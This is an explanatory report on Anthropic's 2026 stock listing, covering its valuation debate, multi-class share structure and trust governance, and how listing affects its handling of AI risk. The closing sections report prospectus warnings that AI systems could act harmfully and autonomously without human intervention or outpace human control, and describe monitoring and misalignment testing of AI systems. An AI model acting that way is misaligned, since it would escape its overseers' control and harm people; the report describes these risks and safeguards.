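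The required growth of 42% a year is less than the 47% Anthropic grew in a single quarter. If Anthropic reached Goldman's $136 billion in 2027, growth of about 30% a year over the following four years would be enough to reach $387 billion. That would still be 1.8 times Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, which Fortune (2026) put at $215.9 billion. Ritter separately reached a similar profit figure, telling Shao that a value above $1.4 trillion needs a path to at least $100 billion of yearly profit and that only a handful of companies have ever earned that much.

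### The case for the price

People who defend the price start with Anthropic's growth. Scott Berg, an analyst at the broker Needham, said that "the history of the world's never seen growth like this before at this scale" (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). He expected revenue to grow 156% in 2027, mainly because businesses are rushing to adopt AI coding agents such as Claude Code. Goldman's forecast implies growth of just over 160%.

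For these forecasts to hold, growth would have to speed up again. Anthropic's revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so Goldman's full-year forecast of about $52 billion leaves roughly $19 billion for the fourth quarter, only about 11% more than the third. To reach $136 billion in 2027, revenue would have to grow by about 25% every quarter. Analysts often forecast the next quarter cautiously, so the fourth quarter may beat that forecast. Anthropic's first results as a public company will be an early test of these forecasts.

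The customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, which gives the forecasts some support. The company argues that businesses will not drop Claude once it is built into their work, but Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, noted that nobody has fully tested this and that companies may cut spending on AI agents in bad times. He also pointed out that the top five customers brought in 25% of revenue, so losing even one could hurt the company.

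Anthropic could also plausibly reach a 25% margin. Tomasz Tunguz, founder of the investment firm Theory Ventures, told Shao that Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, meaning it spends about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of sales. Most of its other spending goes to research and training models. If revenue grows faster than those costs, profits could rise quickly. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, which is unusual for a company growing this fast.

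The most ambitious argument is that AI will speed up its own development. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which Claude helps to build better versions of Claude. If this works, Anthropic could improve its models faster and at lower cost than revenue forecasts assume. But OpenAI and Google could do the same, and he noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic might therefore need the plan to work just to keep up, and much of the benefit could then go to customers through lower prices.

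### The case against it

Critics doubt that the growth will last or that much of it will turn into profit. Damodaran attributed the third-quarter slowdown to gains by OpenAI, a shortage of computing power and some businesses' move to cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. Adding computing power would fix the shortage, but competition from OpenAI and open models could grow as those rivals improve.

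The research firm New Constructs thinks open models will make it hard for companies like Anthropic to charge enough to make a profit. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) quotes the firm as writing, "we don't think Anthropic has a viable business". That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's gross margin, because customers currently pay several times what it costs to serve them. It is less clear whether they will still do so in five years.

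In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) gave reasons to think customers might not stay with Anthropic. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, from Anthropic in first place with 1,503 to OpenAI with 1,481. Users can also now take their saved Claude memories to a competitor. Phalippou accepted that businesses would find it harder to leave.

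Anthropic's fixed computing commitments make any slowdown more dangerous. Phalippou cites the filing of 10 November, which lists total commitments of $900.9 billion, slightly more than a week earlier, and $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. If revenue grew by 42% a year from its third-quarter level, it would total about $690 billion over that period. The $451.6 billion already committed would take about 65% of that revenue, before salaries or any further computing contracts. Computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss.

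Growth of 42% a year looks sufficient in the reverse valuation, but it would leave Anthropic with thin profits, or none, for most of the next four years, because the company has booked enough computing power for faster growth, at least at first. Its own projection for 2028 is well above the 42% path. Some contracts also allow Anthropic to leave early, which would reduce its computing costs.

Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, warned investors off the shares partly for this reason. Chittum reported that Mahoney cited a Financial Times column estimating that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. That is over 50% more than the $387 billion in the reverse valuation.

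If revenue falls short, Anthropic may have to borrow. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told Shao that Anthropic would probably have to pay more to borrow than safer companies because of its existing obligations. Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI was less worried about high computing costs. He argued that paying extra to reach a new capability first can make sense, since products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code earned large revenues once the models were good enough.

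### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion on 28 October, almost exactly what investors paid three weeks later. He used a discounted cash flow model, which forecasts the cash a company will produce and counts money received later as worth less. He assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74% a year, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

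Revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year for ten years to reach $1 trillion. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue was $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. The low end is roughly what Anthropic has projected for 2028, eight years earlier. Because the range is so wide, it is partly luck that his estimate matched the offer price.

New Constructs calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify a value of $2 trillion, which the company was reportedly seeking in October. With a 10% margin after tax, Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035, about 1.4 times the current combined sales of seven of the largest US technology companies. That figure is high largely because the assumed margin is low. At a 25% margin, Anthropic would make the same profit on $1.4 trillion of revenue.

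Its other scenarios gave much lower values:

| New Constructs' scenario | Yearly growth from 2028 | Company value | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | $144 billion | About $8 |
| Middle | 36% | $1.1 trillion | About $61 |

The lowest value, $144 billion, is surprising because the same scenario projects that Anthropic will make $89 billion of operating profit after tax in 2035. At 25 times that profit, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion in 2035, or more than $900 billion today after discounting at 10% a year. New Constructs must therefore have assumed very heavy spending on capacity before 2035, or a much lower value for profits after it.

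Phalippou thought such models were nearly useless for a company in an industry where the leader can change within months. He roughly calculated that a value of $1.4 trillion requires about $56 billion in yearly profit, or $280 billion in revenue at a 20% margin. These figures are lower than those in the reverse valuation mainly because they don't include a return for the buyer while waiting for profits to reach that level.

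### What did the brokers assume?

Nearly all the price targets that brokers published for Anthropic were well above $83. A price target is usually an analyst's estimate of where a stock will trade in about a year.

| Firm | Date in November 2026 | Target or fair value | Main assumption or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melius | 19th | $155 | Long-run profit above $5 a share |
| Needham | 19th | $150 | AI market worth up to 10% of the $56 trillion labor market |
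| Canaccord Genuity | 24th | $135 | Potential to be a leading business technology company |
| Citizens | 19th | $125 | Revenue of $137 billion in 2027 |
| Wedbush | 23rd | $120 | Business adoption of AI still at an early stage |
| New Street | By the 17th | $105 | AI takes 7% of spending on knowledge work by 2030 |
| KGI | 16th | $100 | – |
| Morningstar | 11th | $92 | Discounted cash flow, with a narrow advantage over rivals |
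| Moneybase | 16th | $86.28 | – |

Chittum reported the Canaccord and Wedbush targets, and the last four rows come from 东方财富网's *Anthropic尚未上市便获“买入”评级 机构目标价最高达105美元* (2026). By late November, the most optimistic analyst had a target of $300, according to Zonebourse's *L'analyste le plus optimiste sur Anthropic vise... 300 USD !*.

The $83 price was already optimistic. To earn 10% a year, a buyer at that price needs Anthropic to make roughly the profit forecast by Melius, a firm that rated the stock a "buy". 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius expected long-run profit of more than $5 a share and operating margins above 30%. The reverse valuation requires about $5.35 a share by 2031. Melius's $155 target is about 31 times a profit of $5 a share, which is still several years away.

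*华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (中财网, 2026) describes Needham's assumption about the labor market, which implies a market of up to $5.6 trillion a year. Anthropic would need about 18% of that to reach Damodaran's $1 trillion. That is possible, but a market's size doesn't determine how much of it one company will win or how much profit it will make there.

Citizens gave other reasons: all seven co-founders still work in management, and Anthropic can train and run Claude on four major types of chip. The bank also listed cheap open models among the main risks, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026).

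Goldman Sachs had a stake in the offering as one of the two lead underwriters, which gave it a reason to be optimistic, though Citizens forecast almost the same revenue for 2027. US rules bar an IPO's underwriters and dealers from publishing research on the company for at least ten days afterwards. Needham, Melius, Citizens, Wedbush and Canaccord all published within six days, so they presumably had neither role. Underwriters customarily wait 25 days, which would put the first price targets from Goldman and Morgan Stanley in mid-December.

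MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that by 1 December at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic a "buy", three were neutral and none recommended selling. These ratings are weak evidence that $83 was cheap, because analysts rarely recommend selling any stock and even firms that did not work on the offering may want Anthropic's business in future. The assumptions behind analysts' price targets are more useful than the number of analysts who agree.

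### What if AI stocks are in a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay more for a company than its likely profits justify because they expect to sell at a higher price. *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) described growing doubts about whether the AI industry's enormous spending would pay off.

If AI stocks are in a bubble, valuing Anthropic by comparison with Palantir or SpaceX would overvalue it too. Anthropic's revenue could also fall, because some customers may be spending on AI out of enthusiasm and would stop if the results disappointed them. And new stock could push prices down across the market. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* warned that a wave of giant listings would leave investors with a lot of new stock to absorb.

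The price already reflected some of this. By early November, large investors were pressing for a valuation near $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range Anthropic was seeking. AI stocks had been falling for six weeks when Anthropic set the price. Rob Oliver, an analyst at the broker Baird, thought investors had become "too bearish" about AI. OpenAI has since sought money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $1.4 trillion, partly because Anthropic listed for less than expected, according to a Financial Times report cited by MarketWatch.

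### What happened after other large listings?

Shares in many well-known companies have fallen below their offer price soon after listing. Facebook's did so on their second trading day in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month.

| Company | Offer price | Early trading | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | $38 | Closed its second day at $34.03 | Fell to $17.55 in September 2012; closed above $38 again in August 2013 |
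| Uber, 2019 | $45 | Closed its second day at $37.10 | Still below its first-day close after six months |
| Arm, 2023 | $51 | Closed its second day at $60.75 | Well above $51 a year later |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $135 | Closed its first day at $160.95 | Fell to $108.27 by 5 August; about $138 on 19 November |

Most of these prices come from Phillips. Only Arm, which designs chips, kept its gains. Facebook's shares fell 54% below their offer price before the company proved it could make money from advertising on phones, and it is now one of the most valuable companies in the world.

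Commentators were sure that SpaceX was overpriced, too. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, Ro (2026) recalled confident predictions in June that the stock would fall. It had fallen by August, but it was trading at about $148 in late October.

Market conditions at the time of a listing have not been a reliable guide either. *Anthropic Is Going Public Into a Shaky Market* (Thoelcke, 2026) compares Visa and Facebook, which rose for years after difficult debuts, with Alibaba, which listed in a calm market and then stalled. These few famous companies were chosen with hindsight, so they show only that several outcomes are possible.

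Larger studies find that IPOs tend to do worse than the market over the following years. One reason is that companies often choose to list when prices and enthusiasm are high, as the Swiss bank Julius Baer points out. Carson Group reports that in Ritter's data, even the cheapest IPOs, priced below 5 times sales, returned 41.3% over three years, 1.3 percentage points less than the market. The 14 IPOs priced above 40 times sales also did worse than the market on average, though 14 companies are too few to establish a rule.

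Anthropic's large revenue counts in its favor. Ritter told the brokerage Schwab that sales separate the better IPOs from the worse ones. Companies with little revenue tend to have larger first-day gains, but those with more revenue have done better over three years. However, Anthropic's price is also very high relative to its sales, and hardly any past IPOs have combined such large sales with such a high price, so there is little precedent to learn from.

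The comparison also depends on how long the shares are held. Phillips calculated that $60,000 split equally among his six big technology IPOs at their first-day closing prices would have fallen to $53,654 after six months, while the same sum in an index fund would have grown to $64,110. After three years, the two investments would have been worth the same.

Anthropic's own early share prices are also a poor guide to its value. Between 19 November and 2 December the shares traded between $73.85 and $115.10. Under the assumptions of the reverse valuation, revenue must grow by about 38% a year to justify the lowest price and about 51% to justify the highest. Anthropic's profit margin in 2031 matters more, and nobody learned anything about it in those two weeks. Changing the assumed margin from 15% to 35% moves the required growth by 25 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between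 the lowest and highest prices.

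## Who controls Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares?

Anthropic's seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, together control it. People who buy the shares on the Nasdaq have almost no say. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share. The trust, which has seats for five trustees, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders cannot outvote the trust on those four seats, but they may be able to overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them.

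### Five classes of stock

Only Class A shares were on sale in the IPO. The table combines the terms from Anthropic's 17 November amendment with the number of board seats, which Zinner took from the final prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
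| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The co-founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

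The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The trust's power over its four seats is separate from that vote, so the two can't be added together.

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares exist. If Alder Bakery had 500 ordinary shares and its founders held a share like this, theirs would carry 502 of the 1,002 votes. If the bakery then sold another 500 ordinary shares to the public, the founders' share would carry 1,004 of 2,004 votes, still a majority.

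Anthropic's co-founders hold the share through a limited liability company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists its members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. The members decide by majority, so any four of the seven control the share. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, the seven co-founders' shares make up about 12% of the company, less than Amazon's 14.6% or Google's 13.4%. Neither Amazon nor Google has a vote on general matters.

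Amazon, Google and the other partners can still influence Anthropic as suppliers. Zinner notes that their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though he found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to apply pressure. Lichtenberg writes that Anthropic has given about 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund for charity. Those 846.8 million shares are Class N, so they have no general vote either.

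### What if every public shareholder votes no?

If the co-founders support a proposal at the annual meeting, it passes even if every other shareholder opposes it. Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the votes, and the co-founders' own Class A shares add at least another 6%, which leaves the opposition with at most about 44%. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders generally could not change the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

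The first of two exceptions is a disagreement among the co-founders. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Public shareholders could then decide the matter. Seven co-founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains, but a deadlock becomes more likely if one leaves, because the remaining six could split evenly.

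The other exception comes from Delaware law, which applies because Anthropic is incorporated there. If a charter change would harm the rights of one class of stock in particular, that class normally gets a separate vote. For example, the co-founders could not use the Class F share to strip Class A of its right to dividends unless most Class A votes were also in favor.

Founders of many technology companies keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement gives less power to one person than most do, because no single founder controls the vote as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The minimum stake the founders must hold in the company is also much smaller.

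### Who are the trustees?

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when the company had five directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect only one of them. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

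The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the IPO:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and adviser to the US government on defense and technology |

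*Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reported Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, and Stubbs joined in October. The vacancy dates from August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Before appointing someone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include co-founder Daniela Amodei. The notice gives her an early chance to object, but not a veto.

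Popular AI reports that the trustees have no authority to manage Anthropic or set its strategy. They advise the company's leaders and choose directors. The company must tell them in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That gives them time to ask the directors they chose to stop the action.

### What if the trust wants new directors and the founders object?

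Suppose the trustees lose confidence in the board and decide to replace all four directors they elect, who make up a majority, but the co-founders strongly oppose the change.

The co-founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the trust's seats, because the Class F share has no vote on them. The trustees can use the Class T share to remove the directors in those seats and elect others without support from public shareholders.

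But filling one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can be sure of filling only three by themselves, which is not a majority of a full board of seven. If the co-founders had any influence over that approval, they might be able to delay the fourth appointment and leave the board evenly divided.

A vacancy can have the same effect. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had only three directors in place in early October: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The trust had the right to fill a fourth seat, which would have given it a majority on the board, but that seat had been empty since May. There were three other directors, and under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie.

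If the trustees did fill all four seats, their directors could outvote the other three on most questions, including whether to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They could not remove him from the board, because his seat is one of the three filled by the general vote.

### When can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The co-founders would then have to try to change the trust's powers, which they cannot do alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

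Employees presumably take part in this through Class E stock, which has no financial value. Popular AI describes the stock's purpose as voting on specified protections in the company's structure. The co-founders cannot hold Class E, so it gives employees a check on them as well as on the trust.

The larger the required majorities, the more this protects the trust. If a bare majority of staff were enough, a popular chief executive could probably win an override quickly. If nine-tenths were required, an override would be very unlikely unless the trustees had obviously failed. Anthropic directs investors to the "Description of Capital Stock" section of its prospectus for the terms.

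Stockholders have had a way to overrule the trustees from the beginning. In 2023, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described three ways to amend the trust, one of which let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, because nobody had tried such a trust before and it might work badly.

The company's charter contained no such override before the listing. As loops pointed out, converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The failsafe was in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

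On Mowshowitz's reading, people inside the company now hold the override, so an investor who bought most of the Class A shares could not use it to remove the trust. That protects against commercial pressure, but the trust is supposed to oversee the same people who can overrule it.

Employees would not necessarily side with the co-founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might support trustees who thought the company was abandoning it. But employees also own a lot of stock, so if the trustees wanted to give up revenue for the sake of safety, the vote would affect the value of employees' own savings.

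Employees would have influence even without a formal vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

### What happens as the founders leave?

A co-founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The limit on selling is loose. Lichtenberg reports that co-founders can give away 98% of their stock and keep their say.

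All seven have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If they did so from their current holdings, they would together own about 2.5% of the company and still have a majority of the general vote. If they gave away stock up to the 98% limit, they would own about 0.25%.

The Class F share stays in force while at least three of the seven co-founders remain, and disappears once there have been fewer than three for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could together control 50.1% of the general vote. Reuters reported that the co-founders' successors count towards the minimum, so the share could outlast the careers of its current holders.

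When it goes, Class A shareholders will decide general votes for the first time. But according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms that end in different years. Shareholders who want to replace directors will therefore have to win elections over several years. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect every director annually.

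The trust will still elect four of the seven directors. Its share does not expire, so if the founders left, the trust would be the most powerful body in the company, rather than public shareholders. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

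### What does public benefit status require?

Those rules come from Delaware law. Directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

The law does not specify how much weight each should get. For example, Anthropic's directors could lawfully choose to release a model now, ahead of a competitor, or to spend three more months testing it. A court would normally accept their decision if they had informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and had not chosen something no person of sound judgment would approve.

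The status therefore does more to let directors sacrifice profit than to make them do so. Directors have a good defense if shareholders complain that delaying a model cost them money, and almost as good a defense if they release it early and are accused of neglecting safety.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the directors are also supposed to consider the interests of customers, neighbors of data centers and the public. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

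The $2 million alternative makes a large difference at Anthropic, because two percent of its 13.4 billion shares would be 268 million, worth about $22 billion at the offer price of $83. A $2 million holding is only about 24,100 shares at that price, or 17,900 at the 2 December closing price of $111.78. A small pension fund could meet that minimum alone, and individual investors could meet it by combining their shares.

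Before the IPO, only a few very large investors could have met the 2% requirement, so the listing has made such a suit much easier to start, though no easier to win. The trust probably could not bring one, since it owns a single share with no economic value, but it has less need to sue because it can replace directors.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose. The company has considerable freedom to choose its own goals and measures, and the law does not require an outside audit.

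A company can also give up the status. By default, this requires the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholders' votes, which the co-founders already hold. Any stronger protection would have to come from the company's own charter.

### Which Nasdaq rules can Anthropic skip?

Anthropic is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a listed company in which one person, group or organization holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. KSL attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. The trust would keep that power after the Class F share disappeared, so Anthropic would probably remain a controlled company.

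Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not executives and have no other relationship with the company that would compromise their judgment. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose board candidates. A controlled company is exempt from all three requirements.

Anthropic still needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors to oversee its accounts. The independent directors must also meet regularly without the executives.

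Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and is one of the company's most senior executives, on the nominating and governance committee. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her. The effect is limited because the trust decides who fills four of the board's seats.

Anthropic may have little need for the exemption on independent directors. If the trust fills all four of its seats with people from outside the company, as it did with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, the board will probably have an independent majority anyway. But Nasdaq's rules would not require Anthropic to keep one.

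### Is the trust an AI safety body?

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' backgrounds support him. Their main fields are global health, national security, economics and physics, and none of them made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute.

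The directors the trustees have chosen are similar. In October, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience running large organizations, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe, but neither is an AI specialist.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. That is hard to reconcile with the present membership, though the trustees could easily address this by appointing an AI safety expert to the vacant seat.

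Generalists may make good trustees. The job is mainly to choose directors and judge whether the company's leaders are keeping their promises, and someone who has run a central bank may do that better than a machine learning researcher. Generalists can also take technical advice, but much of it would come from Anthropic's own staff, and trustees without technical knowledge would find it harder to tell when it was wrong.

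Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but Cuéllar went directly from overseeing the company to working for it. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave would remove that doubt about future trustees.

Critics also complained about secrecy. On 22 October, four days before the public filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Two weeks earlier, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trustees could choose. The prospectus then explained how the trustees are chosen and which directors they elect.

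Investors who dislike the structure worry, by contrast, that it leaves the company's leaders too free to ignore them. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, partly because shareholders cannot remove founders who perform badly.

Such companies have done better than that objection suggests. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that extra votes for founders improve performance, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

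### Why did Anthropic choose this design?

Anthropic says it created the trust because directors need someone to hold them to the public purpose when it conflicts with profit. The company expected to face a few "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Trustees with no stake in Anthropic lack the financial reason that ordinary shareholders have to prefer profit at such moments.

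The co-founders' special share serves a related purpose. Anthropic wrote that the co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that they had divided their ownership fairly evenly, which left each of them with a modest stake. With ordinary shares alone, they would have had far too few votes to resist a determined group of investors.

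Splitting power between the trust and the co-founders also protects against either one failing. If the trustees were careless or unreasonable, the co-founders would still elect three directors and could seek the employees' help to overrule them. The trust could replace most of the board if the co-founders lost interest in safety. According to KSL, Anthropic says its plans for when these special shares disappear are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

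The protection is weakest if the co-founders and employees come to favor growth over caution, because together they can overrule the trust. Public shareholders would be unlikely to stop them and might well approve. The design therefore relies heavily on the judgment of the people who already run Anthropic, and Class A shareholders must accept that judgment or sell their shares.

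## Does answering to stock market investors change how Anthropic handles AI risk?

There is little sign so far that listing has made Anthropic less careful, but investors have not yet seriously tested its caution. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 16% that day. Staff shareholdings and the need for more capital give a listed Anthropic reasons to hurry. But investors can sue if it misleads them about its risks, and it disclosed in its share-sale documents an important finding about its research that it had apparently announced nowhere else.

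### What did Anthropic tell buyers about the dangers?

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to "risk factors", the things that could hurt an investor, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX had used 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

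Many of the risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff, but others are very unusual for a share sale. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. People might use AI models to build deadly weapons. Anthropic also warned that as AI systems become more autonomous, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

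Anthropic also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. Yet rapid improvement is central to its business. The company wrote that using AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". As Claude does more of this work, people may no longer be able to follow or control it.

Buyers also learned that caution could cost them money, since Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests.

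Politics was another risk. Anthropic wrote that a safety incident could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and that an incident involving another company's AI could also hurt Anthropic. Some political hostility was visible before the shares went on sale. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) described the November midterm elections as partly defined by a voter backlash against AI and data centers.

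Anthropic also disclosed its disputes with the US government as a risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risk factors included the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's own reputation. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The dispute showed months before the listing that Anthropic would sometimes risk revenue to limit how customers use its models.

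### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own framework of safeguards that tighten as its models become more capable. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote eight days later, as its roadshow opened, that it had met the threshold.

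One of the two ways to meet the threshold is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that.

The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two without AI's help. This is different from doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on things like computing power. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so an increase that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

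Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models have done. The policy allows this because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already finished. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A week earlier, it had described this only as a possibility.

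An outside review suggests the decision was close. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report, including passages withheld from the public. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in the public version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

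Outsiders cannot check the November decision in the same way, because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts. It has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects the acceleration.

Meeting the threshold brings more monitoring, testing and reporting, on Zinner's account, rather than an automatic halt. Anthropic plans to:

- record all critical AI development work, and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by both staff and AI systems;
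- carry out ambitious security research;
- test models systematically for misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports, subject to outside review.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Fear of falling behind competitors therefore limited what Anthropic would promise even before it had public shareholders.

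### Did the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thought so. He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated misalignment mostly as a routine problem. In his view, it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. He also thought Anthropic understated how much it was willing to pay for safety.

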